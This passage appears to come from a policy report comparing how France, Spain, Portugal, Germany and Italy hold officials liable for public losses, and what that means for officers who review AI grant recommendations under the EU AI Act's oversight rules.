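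The rules for committees have the same effect. Only members who voted in favour of a decision are liable for it, so a member who votes against every doubtful grant never has to repay one.

Two rules limit this bias. A refused firm can sue, and if it wins damages, the prosecutor can claim them from the official, as the Genoa doctor had to answer for the patient's compensation. But the firm must realise that the refusal was wrong and think a lawsuit worthwhile. If a court then awards it the grant, the agency has only paid what it already owed, so the official would probably be liable only for the extra costs. Judges must also deduct from the official's liability any benefit that the administration or the community gained from the official's conduct. An officer who approved a firm with 80 employees could argue that the town still got the factory the programme was meant to pay for.

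The bias therefore pushes officials towards refusal, whatever the AI recommends. If the system marks a firm eligible, the officer has a reason to look for problems or to refuse when in doubt. But the officer can accept a finding of ineligibility without opening the file and is unlikely to owe anyone money, even if the system was wrong. Officers might then override more approvals and fewer refusals, so more eligible firms could lose their grants even if the overall agreement rate stayed the same.

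The gross negligence threshold weakens this pressure for officers who read the file. It does little for a firm that the system wrongly rejects, since the officer would have almost no liability for that mistake even without the threshold. The strictest rule on repaying losses would still give the officer hardly any reason to open that firm's file.

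## How France, Spain, Portugal and Germany hold officials liable

In France, Spain, Portugal and Germany, as in Italy, officials can be personally liable for losses of public money. The countries differ in which bodies decide liability, what degree of fault they require and what sanctions they impose. In 2023, France stopped making its public accountants repay losses regardless of fault and began fining officials for serious mistakes instead.

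### France: fines instead of repayment

A French public payment normally involves two people. An authorising officer (*ordonnateur*) decides on the spending and issues a payment order. A public accountant (*comptable public*) then checks the order against the supporting documents and either pays it or refuses. The accountant's job is much like the grants officer's, because somebody else prepares the decisions and the accountant has to catch the few that are wrong.

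Until the end of 2022, an accountant who made an irregular payment could have to cover the loss even if no one proved fault. RYDGE Conseil's *La réforme de la responsabilité financière des gestionnaires publics 3 ans après* (2025), a consultancy's presentation for local officials, describes accountants' liability under the old rules as systematic and authorising officers' liability as theoretical. An ordinance of March 2022 put both groups under the same rules from January 2023.

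The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, now tries these cases, and the Cour d'appel financière hears appeals. The main offence is a breach of the rules on public revenue, spending or property that amounts to a serious fault (*faute grave*) and causes a significant financial loss. The court can fine an official up to six months' pay, but it doesn't order them to repay the loss.

A grants officer who earns 32,000 euros a year would therefore risk at most 16,000. In the earlier economic example, skipping the 5-euro quick check would then cost the officer about 5.30 euros a file in expected fines, so the check would barely be worth the officer's time and a full review wouldn't be. But the court can also publish its judgments in the official gazette, which many officials would probably mind more than the fine.

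### What French judges count as a serious fault

*Arrêts, avis et communications des juridictions financières* (2026), the Cour des comptes' collection of decisions from 2025, includes the clearest French case of a missed check, from Éguilles, a town in Provence. In 2018 a building firm cut its prices by 28% to win a contract with the town, but then billed at the old prices. The accountant had the agreed price list on file but paid 35 orders without noticing, which cost the town 281,505 euros. The accountant's successor paid another 39 and overpaid by almost 700,000 euros before discovering the mistake in 2020.

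In May 2025 the court fined the first accountant 7,500 euros. The defence had pointed to understaffing, a heavy workload and the town's share of the blame. The judges replied that working conditions can affect the penalty but not whether a fault is serious. They considered this fault serious because checking the calculation is a fundamental duty, the accountant had repeatedly failed to do it, and the payments were large. The appeal court agreed in December 2025 but reduced the fine to 3,000 euros, partly because the lower court had counted four payments that the prosecutor hadn't included.

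An Italian officer can cite a workload of sixty files a day to deny that the negligence was gross. Under the reasoning in Éguilles, a French officer could cite that workload only to ask for a smaller fine. French judges also give weight to repetition, which is relevant to rubber-stamping because an officer who approves 500 files unread could have started reading them at any point.

By the time of the trial, the building firm had returned the money. Under the old rules, this would have prevented an order to repay. The judges held that repayment does not undo the new offence, because they assess the loss at the time of the fault. The court may waive the penalty if someone has repaired the damage, but it refused here because the firm had paid no interest and the accountant had done nothing to recover the money.

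In another case, a swindler posed as the new factor (a company that buys a supplier's unpaid invoices) on a road contract in the département of Eure. The deputy finance director and the deputy paymaster let through five payments worth 791,023 euros, although the documents plainly contradicted each other and three of the payment orders came with invoices identical to ones made out to a different factor. The deputy paymaster asked the bank that was actually owed the money to confirm the change. But the paymaster then accepted an email from a supposed manager at the bank without verifying the sender's identity, even though the public finance directorate had warned accountants about a wave of transfer frauds.

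The court fined each official 2,500 euros, and the paymaster's appeal failed in February 2025. I think this is the most useful French case for AI review because the paymaster did make a check, but it couldn't expose the fraud, since the answer may well have come from the swindler. An officer who doubts an AI recommendation and asks the same system to confirm it makes a similar mistake. The judges also expected extra care because of the warnings. If an agency warns its staff that the system is misreading staff numbers, a court could likewise expect more care from them.

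In October 2025 the appeal court went further in a case about furniture from the château de Grignon. State officials had sold the furniture even though some of it was public property that can't legally be sold. The official in charge of the sale hadn't made sure that anyone properly checked the items against the inventory. The judges held that breaking an essential rule on managing public property is a serious fault in itself. If they also treated the eligibility check for grants as an essential rule, approving a file unread could be a serious fault in itself too. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

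French officials who followed orders can have a good defence. In January 2025 the court cleared the director of an animal welfare foundation over property purchases made without the board's authorisation, because the director had acted on the president's instructions. The president was liable instead. A manager who told grants officers to accept every AI recommendation could likewise be liable for their approvals.

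### How large a loss has to be

French judges decide whether a loss is significant by comparing it with the finances of the organisation or department concerned. The table shows what they compared the loss with in four cases. The figures for Marana-Golo, a group of municipalities in Corsica that failed to collect its water bills, come from RYDGE Conseil.

| Case | Loss | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
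| Eure | €791,023 | €161 million of investment spending | 0.5% |
| Grignon | €218,981 | €10 million annual turnover of the sales office | 2.2% |
| Éguilles | €281,505 | €6.6 million of equipment spending | 4.3% |
| Marana-Golo | About €300,000 | €3.4 million of water revenue | 9% |

The judges called all four losses significant, including the one in Eure, which was about 0.1% of the département's whole budget. No fixed percentage makes a loss significant, so officials can't easily tell in advance whether one will count. A wrong grant of 100,000 euros is 1% of a programme worth 10 million euros but 0.01% of one worth a billion. The same careless approval could lead to a fine at a small agency but not at a large one, unless the court compared the loss with the budget of the official's own department.

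The requirement has led to acquittals. The former heads of Alpexpo, which runs an exhibition centre in Grenoble, faced a charge of serious fault over a sum of money. *La responsabilité des gestionnaires publics* (2025), a summary of judgments, puts the sum at 12,000 euros. The judges acquitted them because the prosecutor hadn't established a significant loss caused by serious faults. The prosecutor appealed, but the Cour d'appel financière (2024) confirmed the acquittal.

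In Marana-Golo, the accountants said the individual bills were small. The court added up the losses over the whole period, found that the accountants had ignored many warnings, and fined two of them 5,000 and 4,000 euros. This matters for AI systems that make many small mistakes, because a single wrong payment of 500 euros would hardly be significant, but a thousand might be.

French courts have issued few judgments so far. In a presentation, the Chambre régionale des comptes Bretagne (2025), the regional audit chamber for Brittany, counted 20 between January 2023 and early February 2025. The Cour des comptes' collection contains extracts from 14 decisions of 2025 on public managers, some purely procedural, but it is a selection and may overlap slightly with the earlier count. The national total by the start of 2026 was therefore probably a few dozen. By comparison, prosecutors in Lazio alone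 brought 81 claims in 2025.

French officials still complain about the new rules. In May 2025 Senator Darnaud told the government that the unclear definition of serious fault was inhibiting officials and making them more cautious, but gave no measurement of how often they now avoid decisions. Defence costs may explain their fear better than the penalties do, since there have been only a few dozen judgments, with fines of a few thousand euros. In January 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that officials on trial before the Cour des comptes have no right to their employer's legal protection, so they may have to pay for a defence even if they are acquitted.

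### Whether French accountants now check less

If fear of repaying losses kept accountants careful, they should have become less careful after 2022. No published evaluation seems to have tested this by comparing payment errors before and after the reform.

The Cour des comptes called the first year's results promising, but the court runs the new system, and a smooth start for its judges doesn't show how carefully accountants check payments. The government was also trying to improve financial controls at the same time, and the finance ministry's budget and public finance directorates set up a working group for this in summer 2022 (Direction du budget/Direction générale des Finances publiques, 2023). Before the reform, Bassères had recommended in *Responsabilisation des gestionnaires publics* giving managers more freedom and redirecting the controls on them. Any change in the number of errors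 since 2023 could come from one of these measures.

The judgments don't help much either, because they mostly concern old conduct. The overpayments in Éguilles date from 2019 and 2020, and those in Eure from around 2018. At that time, accountants could still be made to repay losses even when they weren't at fault, yet the two accountants in Éguilles made 74 wrong payments in a row. Their case, like that of the carabinieri who co-signed the cashier's cheques for ten years, shows that strict rules can fail. The cases don't show how often this happens, because the payments that accountants correctly refused never reached the court.

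The reform may also have affected the two groups of officials differently. Accountants used to risk repaying the whole loss and now risk only a fine for serious faults. Authorising officers, whose liability used to be theoretical, now face a real court. If liability makes people careful, authorising officers should now send fewer wrong payment orders, while accountants should catch a smaller share of them. The number of wrong payments might then stay the same even though both groups behave differently. To detect this, an evaluation would have to recheck a random sample of payment orders from before and after 2023, including those that accountants refused.

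### Spain: repayment for serious negligence

In Spain the Tribunal de Cuentas both audits public bodies and tries individuals. Under a 1988 law (BOE, 1988), officials must compensate the state for the whole loss from a decision that breaks the rules if they acted with intent or serious negligence. Fernández García (2013) explains in *La responsabilidad contable* that this liability is closely tied to the duty to account for public money, and that the harmful act has to be apparent from the accounts. A Spanish audit judge, like an Italian one, would therefore not see an officer's wrongful refusal of an eligible firm.

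*La culpabilidad en la responsabilidad contable* (Entrena Fabré, 2026) reviews how the court defines serious negligence. A person is seriously negligent if they omit precautions that a normally prudent person would take, and slightly negligent if they omit only those that an extremely cautious person would take. Spain's "serious" negligence is therefore very close to what other countries call ordinary negligence. A Spanish officer who failed to compare the application form with the annual accounts could easily be seriously negligent, while a German or Italian court might require something worse.

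Spanish judges have disagreed about how far a manager may rely on other people's checks. A university foundation paid the director of a master's course 15,000 euros, although the approved budget allowed only 7,800. Two employees had validated the invoice before the foundation's managing director ordered the payment. The judge at first instance found the managing director grossly negligent for not asking what the invoices were for and whether they matched the budget. Although the foundation ran 468 courses, the judge said that a careful manager sets up controls and watches them closely until sure they can be trusted.

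The court's appeal chamber reversed this in April 2024. The managing director had taken up the post after the budget was approved, had followed the payment procedure and had no duty to recheck every amount that competent staff had already validated.

This judgment protects the person at the end of a chain of human checks. A grants officer who approves an AI recommendation and is the only person supposed to read the file is in the position of the two employees, and the judgment gives little indication of what would have happened to them. A director who signs a list of grants after officers have reviewed the files has a much better claim to the same protection.

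In July 2025 the appeal chamber was stricter with the managing director of another public body, which was trying to recover money it had wrongly paid to 39 employees. The director had left the work to staff and a specialised law firm, and some of the proceedings missed their deadline. The lower court had excused the director for not knowing the rule. The appeal judges held the director liable, noting that the director had signed the documents opening the proceedings and that those documents cited the relevant decree.

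Entrena Fabré, a lawyer in private practice, thinks this comes dangerously close to liability without fault, because the director had taken outside advice and tried to recover the money. This is a fair objection to holding managers liable for every mistake a specialist makes. It is weaker when the manager signed a document that contained the necessary information, and an unread approval is hard to defend for the same reason.

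Unclear rules can excuse an official's mistake. A town had paid its secretary a supplement for extra duties during sick leave, and the first judge held the mayor and two internal auditors liable for the loss. Judgment 3/2026 overturned that decision. There was no clear rule on the supplement and no settled case law, and one of the auditors had reviewed only one month's payroll, after colleagues had passed five others without objection. An official who accepted an AI system's mistake about seasonal workers might also be excused if the programme's rules on counting them were vague, but accepting its mistake about a plain limit of 50 employees would not be excused.

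A Spanish official who follows a superior's order escapes liability only if they first warn in writing, with reasons, that the order is careless or illegal. If a manager told officers to accept every AI recommendation, obeying without objecting would not protect them, though it might in France. This gives Spanish officers a reason to record their doubts about a system. But the warning protects the officer even if the manager ignores it, so it may not improve the decisions.

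Overwork is also only a limited excuse in Spain. Officials whose negligence merely allowed somebody else to cause a loss can escape liability by proving that they lacked the staff or equipment to do their duty. Officials who carried out the harmful act themselves don't have this statutory defence. In a 2004 judgment, the court held that an official who knows about organisational problems must take more care because of them. A grants officer with sixty files a day would be safest reporting the problem and slowing down.

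### Portugal: ordinary negligence and protected politicians

Portugal's Tribunal de Contas can order officials to repay unlawful payments and can fine them. Under its organising law, Law 98/97, in the version in force in 2025, any fault is enough for liability, including ordinary negligence. But if the official was only negligent, the judges may reduce or waive the debt, provided they give reasons.

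This differs from a gross negligence threshold, even if the official pays nothing in both systems. A German officer who makes an ordinary mistake owes nothing from the start, while a Portuguese officer depends on the judges' leniency and may therefore be more careful, or more frightened. That uncertainty could easily produce the excess caution that Craswell and Calfee describe.

The fines range from 2,550 to 18,360 euros (25 to 180 procedural units of 102 euros each). The maximum for negligence is half as high. The court can impose a fine in addition to ordering repayment.

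Government ministers are much better protected from liability than officials. They are liable only if they failed to consult the competent services, or if those services advised them in accordance with the law and they decided otherwise. Since 2017 the same rule has covered the members of local executives, such as mayors. Officials can be liable for advice to politicians or managers that doesn't explain the matter in accordance with the law.

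If a mayor signs a list of grants that an officer drew up by copying the AI's recommendations, the mayor is probably not liable, because the mayor consulted the competent service and followed its advice. The officer who gave the advice may be liable. The rule makes politicians more willing to follow their staff, which is good when the staff have read the files, but it leaves the mayor with no financial reason to ask whether they have.

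### Germany: the employer has to sue

Under Article 34 of the Basic Law, when the German state has compensated a citizen, it can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence. The statutes on federal and state civil servants apply the same threshold to officials who have damaged their employer directly, as in the grants example. These statutes set no cap, so a grossly negligent officer could owe the full 100,000 euros.

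Administrative courts, rather than ordinary courts, usually decide disputes about direct losses. German courts generally treat negligence as gross if someone breaches the duty of care to an unusually high degree and ignores what should have been obvious to anybody. An officer who never opened a file with the figure of 80 employees on its first page would have difficulty denying gross negligence, but would have a better chance if the figure was in an annex.

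Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, must notify a federal authority if it believes the authority has a claim for damages. The authority then has to pursue the claim, so the official's opponent is the employer and not an independent prosecutor. The audit office doesn't try officials itself.

An agency that sued an officer for approving a wrong AI recommendation would have to explain in court why it bought the system, what it knew about the errors and how many files it expected the officer to review each day. It might prefer to accept the loss. Italian and French prosecutors don't have this reason to hold back, although they also bring few cases.

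### The same officer in five countries

The table compares the rules for an officer who earns 32,000 euros a year and unintentionally causes a loss of 100,000 euros. The last column gives the legal maximum, excluding legal costs and disciplinary measures, if the officer is solely responsible.

| Country | Who decides | Minimum fault | Most the officer could owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Cour des comptes | Serious fault causing a significant loss | €16,000 fine |
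| Spain | Tribunal de Cuentas | Serious negligence | €100,000 |
| Portugal | Tribunal de Contas | Ordinary negligence | €100,000, which the court can reduce or waive, and a fine of up to €9,180 |
| Germany | Administrative courts | Gross negligence | €100,000 |
| Italy since 2026 | Corte dei conti | Gross negligence | €30,000 |

Comparing how well officials in these countries review AI recommendations would not show whether the liability threshold makes a difference. Portugal has a lower threshold than Germany, but it also has an audit court that tries individuals, a power to waive debts and special protection for politicians. Spain and Germany use similar words for the required degree of fault, but the Spanish definition seems to cover milder mistakes. Officials' workloads, training and software also differ, and any of these could affect how many errors they catch.

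None of the French and Spanish cases described here involved an automated recommendation. The officials had relied on colleagues, suppliers, lawyers or a swindler's email, and the judges asked what each official could have discovered from the available documents. Judges could ask the same question about an officer who relied on an AI system, but they would first have to decide whether its recommendation counts as a colleague's validation, as in the Spanish foundation case, or only as another document that the officer should have checked.

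## Whether lower liability changes how carefully people work

From July 2020 to the end of 2025, Italy's liability shield made officials liable for their actions only in cases of intent. This should have been a good test of the liability threshold itself. If liability makes people careful, more careless mistakes should have got through during that period.

Lower liability could affect officials' work in several ways. A grants officer who fears a claim may leave an application undecided for months, or refuse a doubtful firm because a refusal is easier to defend. The officer may also read the firm's annual accounts more carefully. Researchers have studied delay and defensive decisions quite often, but they have rarely measured how carefully people check, and the review of AI recommendations depends on that care.

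### Five and a half years of the shield

No published study seems to have isolated the shield's effect on speed, spending or errors. In *Defensive Bureaucracy in Italy*, Lorenzoni (2023) thought it was still too soon to assess the shield three years after it took effect.

Public spending on some projects sped up in those years. Writing in Il Sole 24 Ore about the Bank of Italy's annual report, Dominelli says that by the end of 2025 Italy had allocated 85% of its recovery-plan money and spent 54%. The share spent was almost 10 percentage points higher than at the same stage of an earlier round of EU funds. Public works also took less time, especially at stages that administrations control directly, such as awarding contracts. Supporters of the shield could cite this as evidence, because an official has to sign to award a contract.

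But slides by Mocetti (2025) of the Bank of Italy show that the decree creating the shield also changed the contract values at which authorities can skip an open tender. In earlier slides, Mocetti (2024) estimated that the wider use of such discretionary procedures cut the time to award a contract by about 30%. Awarding a contract directly instead of negotiating with several firms saved about 20 days, regardless of whether officials feared the audit court.

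The decree also narrowed the crime of abuse of office, which many officials feared too, and required administrations to publish how long their procedures took. The recovery plan then brought money and deadlines. In the second half of 2023, Italy introduced a new procurement code and revised the recovery plan, and the Parliamentary Budget Office had to evaluate the two together in *Reform of the Contracts Code and redefinition of the NRRP* (2025). Also in 2023, the government stopped the audit court from examining recovery-plan projects while they were under way, according to Pubusa's *Le modifiche alla disciplina della Corte dei conti*. Any of these changes could have made officials work faster, and some could have made them more careless.

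The shield also covered officials all over Italy from the same day, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. A study could compare regions where the audit court had convicted many officials with regions where it had convicted few. If the shield worked by removing fear, it should have sped up work more in the regions with many convictions.

Counting claims wouldn't help much in measuring how carefully officials work. Prosecutors could no longer win a case over a grossly negligent action, so the number of such claims should have fallen even if officials were making more mistakes. As in France, someone would have to recheck a sample of old decisions.

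The shield doesn't seem to have ended officials' fear of liability, either. Cifarelli (2023) wrote in *Fiscal Liability and Defensive Bureaucracy Between Perception, Causes and Remedies* that this fear was still slowing down administrations, at least as decision-makers perceived it. Lorenzoni agreed that the problem seemed unsolved and suggested that the shield might even make it worse, since Italian law doesn't allow people to insure against losses they cause on purpose. The lack of insurance should worry only officials who think a prosecutor might mistake their carelessness for intent.

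Foà (2025), in *Oltre lo "scudo erariale"*, warned that provisions on insurance and advisory opinions in the bill that became Law 1/2026 would leave officials "anaesthetised". This could well happen, but he gave no measurements.

### How much fear slows officials down

The best Italian measurement of delay predates the shield. In a 2019 study, the lawyer Stefano Battini and the economist Francesco Decarolis measured the time between the end of a public project's design phase and the call for tenders, when little should be happening. They compared it with the number of procurement judgments by the local section of the audit court. Battaglia, Battini and colleagues (2021) report in *Burocrazia difensiva* that one more judgment increased the delay by about 1%.

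They treat this as a causal effect and call it very small. For a 200-day delay, the effect would be two days. It may be even smaller, because a region with badly run projects could have both more trials and longer delays.

A few very expensive decisions may not show up in an average. Battaglia and colleagues describe the Bisagno, a stream in Genoa that needed work to stop it flooding. A losing bidder had challenged the contract in court. If the commissioner in charge went ahead with the work and the bidder later won compensation, the commissioner might have had to repay it. The commissioner waited for the judgment, and the work stopped for about three years.

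Brazil provides stronger evidence that scrutiny can stop officials from acting. Its federal government audited how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money. Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros (2016), in *Is Corruption Good for Your Health?*, found that the programme greatly reduced corruption in health spending, but that immunisation coverage and the supply of hospital beds got worse. Spending fell so much that corruption per unit of money spent rose. The researchers suggest that officials bought less either because they could no longer profit from it or because they feared punishment for procurement mistakes. The data can't separate these explanations, and only the second resembles the case of an honest grants officer who stops approving applications.

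### Surveys of defensive decisions

Surveys usually find far more fear than these delays suggest. The best-known Italian one is a 2017 survey by FPA, a company that runs events and research on public administration. SIVeMP Veneto's *Allarme dipendenti pubblici, la burocrazia è in aumento*, which reproduces a newspaper report, reports a sample of 1,700 people, 80% of them public employees. Respondents thought bureaucracy had grown over the previous five years, and 62% called it an "act of defence". Battaglia and colleagues, who put the sample at almost 1,500 public employees, add that most respondents saw defensive administration as a real and growing problem.

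The 62% is hard to interpret because respondents were judging the system they work in, not reporting their own decisions. A clerk who is tired of pointless forms might well agree that bureaucracy is defensive without ever having feared the audit court.

In *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), 950 managers in a large German public administration read a definition of defensive decisions and then said how many of their ten most important decisions in the previous 12 months had "a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent of the managers reported at least one, and 17% reported five or more.

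The managers who answered may not be typical. The invitation went to the heads of sections, who were supposed to forward it to the managers below them, and so on down six levels. The researchers estimate that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 of about 20,000 managers. They think defensive decision-making is probably more common than the survey found, because bosses who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded the email and people tend to under-report this kind of behaviour. But "a defensive component" is a broad phrase, and a manager who made the right decision and then wrote a long memo to justify it could easily count that decision.

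Battini and Decarolis tried to avoid this problem. In late April 2020, about three months before the shield, they emailed 1,443 Italian officials who manage public contracts, and 538 replied. Their survey, reported in *Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva* (2020), began with four practical scenarios and mentioned defensive administration only later. In one scenario, which was much like the Bisagno case, officials were asked whether to go ahead with a contract or wait for the final ruling on a legal challenge.

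In three of the scenarios, 75% to 87% of the officials chose the non-defensive option, and typically 10% to 20% chose the defensive one. But when the same officials read a definition of defensive behavior and estimated how often they acted that way, they gave much higher figures. The table shows their answers separately for officials who had taken courses at Italy's National School of Administration and for the others.

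| | Former students of the school | Other officials |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive share of their administration's decisions (average) | 53% | 46% |
| Defensive share of their own decisions (average) | 31% | 29% |
| Have insurance against administrative liability | 32% | 57% |
| Average yearly premium of those insured | €285 | €388 |

People may blame their colleagues more readily than themselves, which would explain the gap between the first two rows. Battini and Decarolis also point out that four scenarios can't cover every way of being defensive, so the true share could be above 20%. Another explanation they consider is that officials overestimated defensive administration because they had heard so much about it.

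The premiums suggest that insurers were far less worried than the officials. An insurer that charges 285 euros a year loses money if more than about one customer in 350 costs it 100,000 euros in a year. Officials may still have good reason to buy a policy, because a rare claim could ruin them, but the risk of one is a poor explanation for a third of their decisions.

The result was very different in the fourth scenario, where about 80% of the officials wanted to ask ANAC, Italy's anti-corruption authority, for an opinion that the law didn't require. Skipping the opinion meant going against a finance ministry recommendation, whereas going ahead in the scenario about the legal challenge was in line with what the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, had indicated. Battini and Decarolis suggest that the position of an authoritative body may have influenced choices in both scenarios.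 If so, the officials mostly followed that position, whether it was bold or cautious. Agencies that give an AI system official status therefore risk having officials follow its recommendations in the same way.

All three surveys took place when officials were liable for gross negligence but not for ordinary negligence. They show that many officials report defensive decisions under that threshold, but not whether a lower threshold would produce more. The German managers' 25% is fairly close to the Italian officials' 30%, although Germany has no audit court that tries individuals. Because the questions differed, this is only weak evidence that something other than the audit court matters.

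The researchers behind the German survey asked whether a team's first reaction to an error is to look for the person responsible, and identified this habit as a major cause of defensive decisions. In a later experiment with 315 managers in a large organisation, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, found that managers made more defensive decisions when it was both unsafe to admit mistakes and their leader seemed inauthentic. For Italy, Battini, Bottino and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilità pubbliche in trasformazione*, consider complicated rules the main explanation, because they make mistakes more likely and so make any liability more frightening. Raising the liability threshold does not simplify the rules or change how leaders behave.

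### Avoiding the procedure that auditors check most

Audits can also affect which option officials choose when they do act. In Chile, the law encourages public bodies to buy through open auctions, which have more rules than direct contracts and therefore give auditors more to check. The national audit office used a score to help decide which bodies to audit, and *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) compares bodies just above and just below a cut-off in that score. Audited bodies later used fewer auctions and more direct contracts.

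This is nearly the opposite of what the law was meant to achieve. The officials had learned which procedure raised more questions, and hadn't necessarily become less honest or careful. A grants agency could make the same mistake by auditing every override of its AI's recommendations but hardly any approvals that follow them. Officers would soon learn that agreeing with the system was less trouble, even if each audit was fair.

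Medicine has better measurements of defensive decisions than public administration, because hospitals record treatments, costs and outcomes. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a US military rule that barred active-duty soldiers from suing over negligent treatment in a military hospital. Their families could sue over treatment in the same hospital, and everybody could sue over treatment in a civilian one.

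Soldiers are fitter than their families, so comparing the two groups in military hospitals can't isolate the effect of immunity. The researchers therefore also compared them in civilian hospitals, where both could sue. They also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which sent patients to civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. They reported suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

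In a survey that Artinger and colleagues cite, 93% of US doctors said they practised defensive medicine in some form. This can be consistent with the 5% figure, because a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a year can truthfully say yes. The 5% figure is the better guide to how much behaviour would change under a different liability rule.

In the military study, the federal government paid any damages when a soldier's spouse sued over treatment in a military hospital, so the doctor mainly risked an investigation and a mark on their professional record. These risks seem to have been enough to make doctors order more care. An official who is protected from repayment but still has to answer an auditor's questions might behave the same way.

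### What is known about checking

The patients' outcomes are also indirect evidence of how carefully the doctors worked. If immunity had made doctors much more careless, soldiers should have done worse, so the results are reassuring. But most soldiers are young enough to recover from many mistakes, and nurses and colleagues catch others. A grants officer who doesn't open a file may have nobody to catch the mistake. Doctors may also be more careful because they see the patient they might hurt, while the officer sees a green tick.

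An experiment in Brazil came closer to measuring this kind of official work. Zamboni and Litschig (*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, 2018) report that the federal audit agency temporarily raised the yearly chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points in randomly selected municipalities. The share of procurement processes with irregularities fell by about 15 percentage points, and the whole reduction came from irregularities that involved mismanagement or corruption. But they found no evidence that the higher audit risk improved compliance with the rules of Bolsa Família, a cash benefit for poor families.

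The contrast is interesting because reviewing grants is more like running a benefit programme than like procurement. One possible reason for the difference is that officials can simply stop rigging a tender, whereas applying benefit rules correctly takes staff, time and information that a threat doesn't provide. The experiment raised the chance of being caught but not the amount anyone had to repay, and neither part of it involved officials approving somebody else's recommendation.

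Laboratory experiments have tested liability more directly. In *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019), participants in groups of four chose between a harmless action that earned them 6 units of play money and a harmful one that earned 14, 16, 20 or 22, depending on luck. The harmful action cost the other three players 4 units each, or 12 in total. It did more harm than good when it earned 14 or 16, because the player gained only 8 or 10 units more than from the harmless action.

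In one experiment, some groups had no liability rule. In others, players had to pay damages either whenever they caused harm or only when they were negligent, defined as causing harm greater than their extra gain. Under the weak version of each rule, players who owed damages had to pay only half of the time. Their expected payment was 6 units, so a selfish player would still have gained at least 2 on average by doing harm. Even so, groups with weak rules did substantially better overall than groups with none. Deffains and colleagues conclude that a liability rule makes people give more weight to the losses they cause, in addition to any effect of the money.

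If officials respond similarly, the grants table in the economic models underestimated the effect of rare lawsuits. An officer with a 0.2% chance of being pursued may still do the quick check, because the rule reminds them that the loss matters. But the players openly chose to cause harm and knew exactly how much. An officer who doesn't look at the accounts doesn't know whether there is any harm, so the possibility is much easier to ignore.

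Deffains and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which players could pay for precautions, which is more like checking a file. In a 2014 experiment by Angelova (not the Angelova who studied bail judges), roughly half of the participants paid for precautions even when they had no liability. A 2016 experiment by Eisenberg and Engel separated three reasons why a negligence rule works: it reminds people how they ought to behave, exposes them to blame, and may cost them money. The first two had an effect even when there was no human victim, which is encouraging for decisions about public funds, where the loss falls on a budget.

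Like the flight-simulator studies, these experiments suggest that raising the threshold to gross negligence would reduce checking by less than the economic models predict. But none of them compared gross with ordinary negligence, and paying a few units for "care" with one click takes much less effort than reading a file attentively for half an hour.

What officials check also matters. Half of the former students in Battini and Decarolis's survey said they spent at least 75% of their time making sure their decisions complied with transparency and anti-corruption rules. For the other officials, the median was 50%. These figures are hard to take literally, but they suggest that officials put a good deal of careful work into the paperwork around a decision. Battaglia and colleagues similarly describe defensive behaviour as formal respect for the rules with less concern for the results. A grants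 officer could fill in every required form for the firm with 80 employees and never compare its application with its accounts. If lower liability cut the time spent on forms, the officer might use the time saved to read the accounts, or to approve the next file sooner.

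## What European law requires of a human reviewer

Before a court can find an officer negligent for approving a recommendation without reading the file, it has to decide that the officer should have read it. An Italian court will look for a clear rule that required this, because Law 1/2026 mentions broken rules but not missed checks. Many European and Italian rules now cover human review of AI, but almost all of them bind the company that built the system or the agency that uses it, rather than the officer.

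### The vendor's duty and the agency's duty

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, here the agency, must assign suitable people to oversee it.

Article 14 covers the provider's part. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
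- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it

A vendor would breach Article 14 if its system showed officers a green tick and gave them no way to reject it. The vendor has complied if the screen lets officers do everything the article lists, even if they click approve without looking.

The requirement that most directly addresses rubber-stamping is awareness of automation bias, and a vendor could try to meet it with an on-screen notice. In Skitka's flight experiments, a written reminder to verify made no difference. Training about specific errors worked better, but training and workload are mostly up to the agency.

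Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the vendor's instructions and monitor the system's performance. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, so an officer who has read them can't easily claim at trial not to have known that it makes errors.

Article 26 lets the agency organise its own staff and resources and sets no limit on how many files one person may review in a day.

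The agency must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The Italian state has five years to claim a loss, so the logs could be gone before a prosecutor asks for them. The logs record how the system operated, but they need not show which documents the officer opened.

The AI Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for the police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. This shows that EU lawmakers can prescribe a review procedure, but even here they don't specify what the two people must look at.

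### Later than planned, and not for every system

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026), a law firm's summary, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, the act's list of sensitive uses. For high-risk AI in certain products covered by EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the amending law, explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Agencies may have longer for systems they already use, since the original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

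Until then a court can't treat a breach of Article 26 as unlawful. It could still use the article as evidence of what a careful agency does, though a defence lawyer would point out that lawmakers chose to delay it.

Article 4 requires agencies to promote AI literacy, meaning the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. Its chapter has applied since 2 February 2025, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms. The July amendments weakened the duty. Agencies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough, but now they only need to take measures to support staff in learning. An agency that offers one optional webinar may well have complied, and an untrained officer will find it harder to blame the agency.

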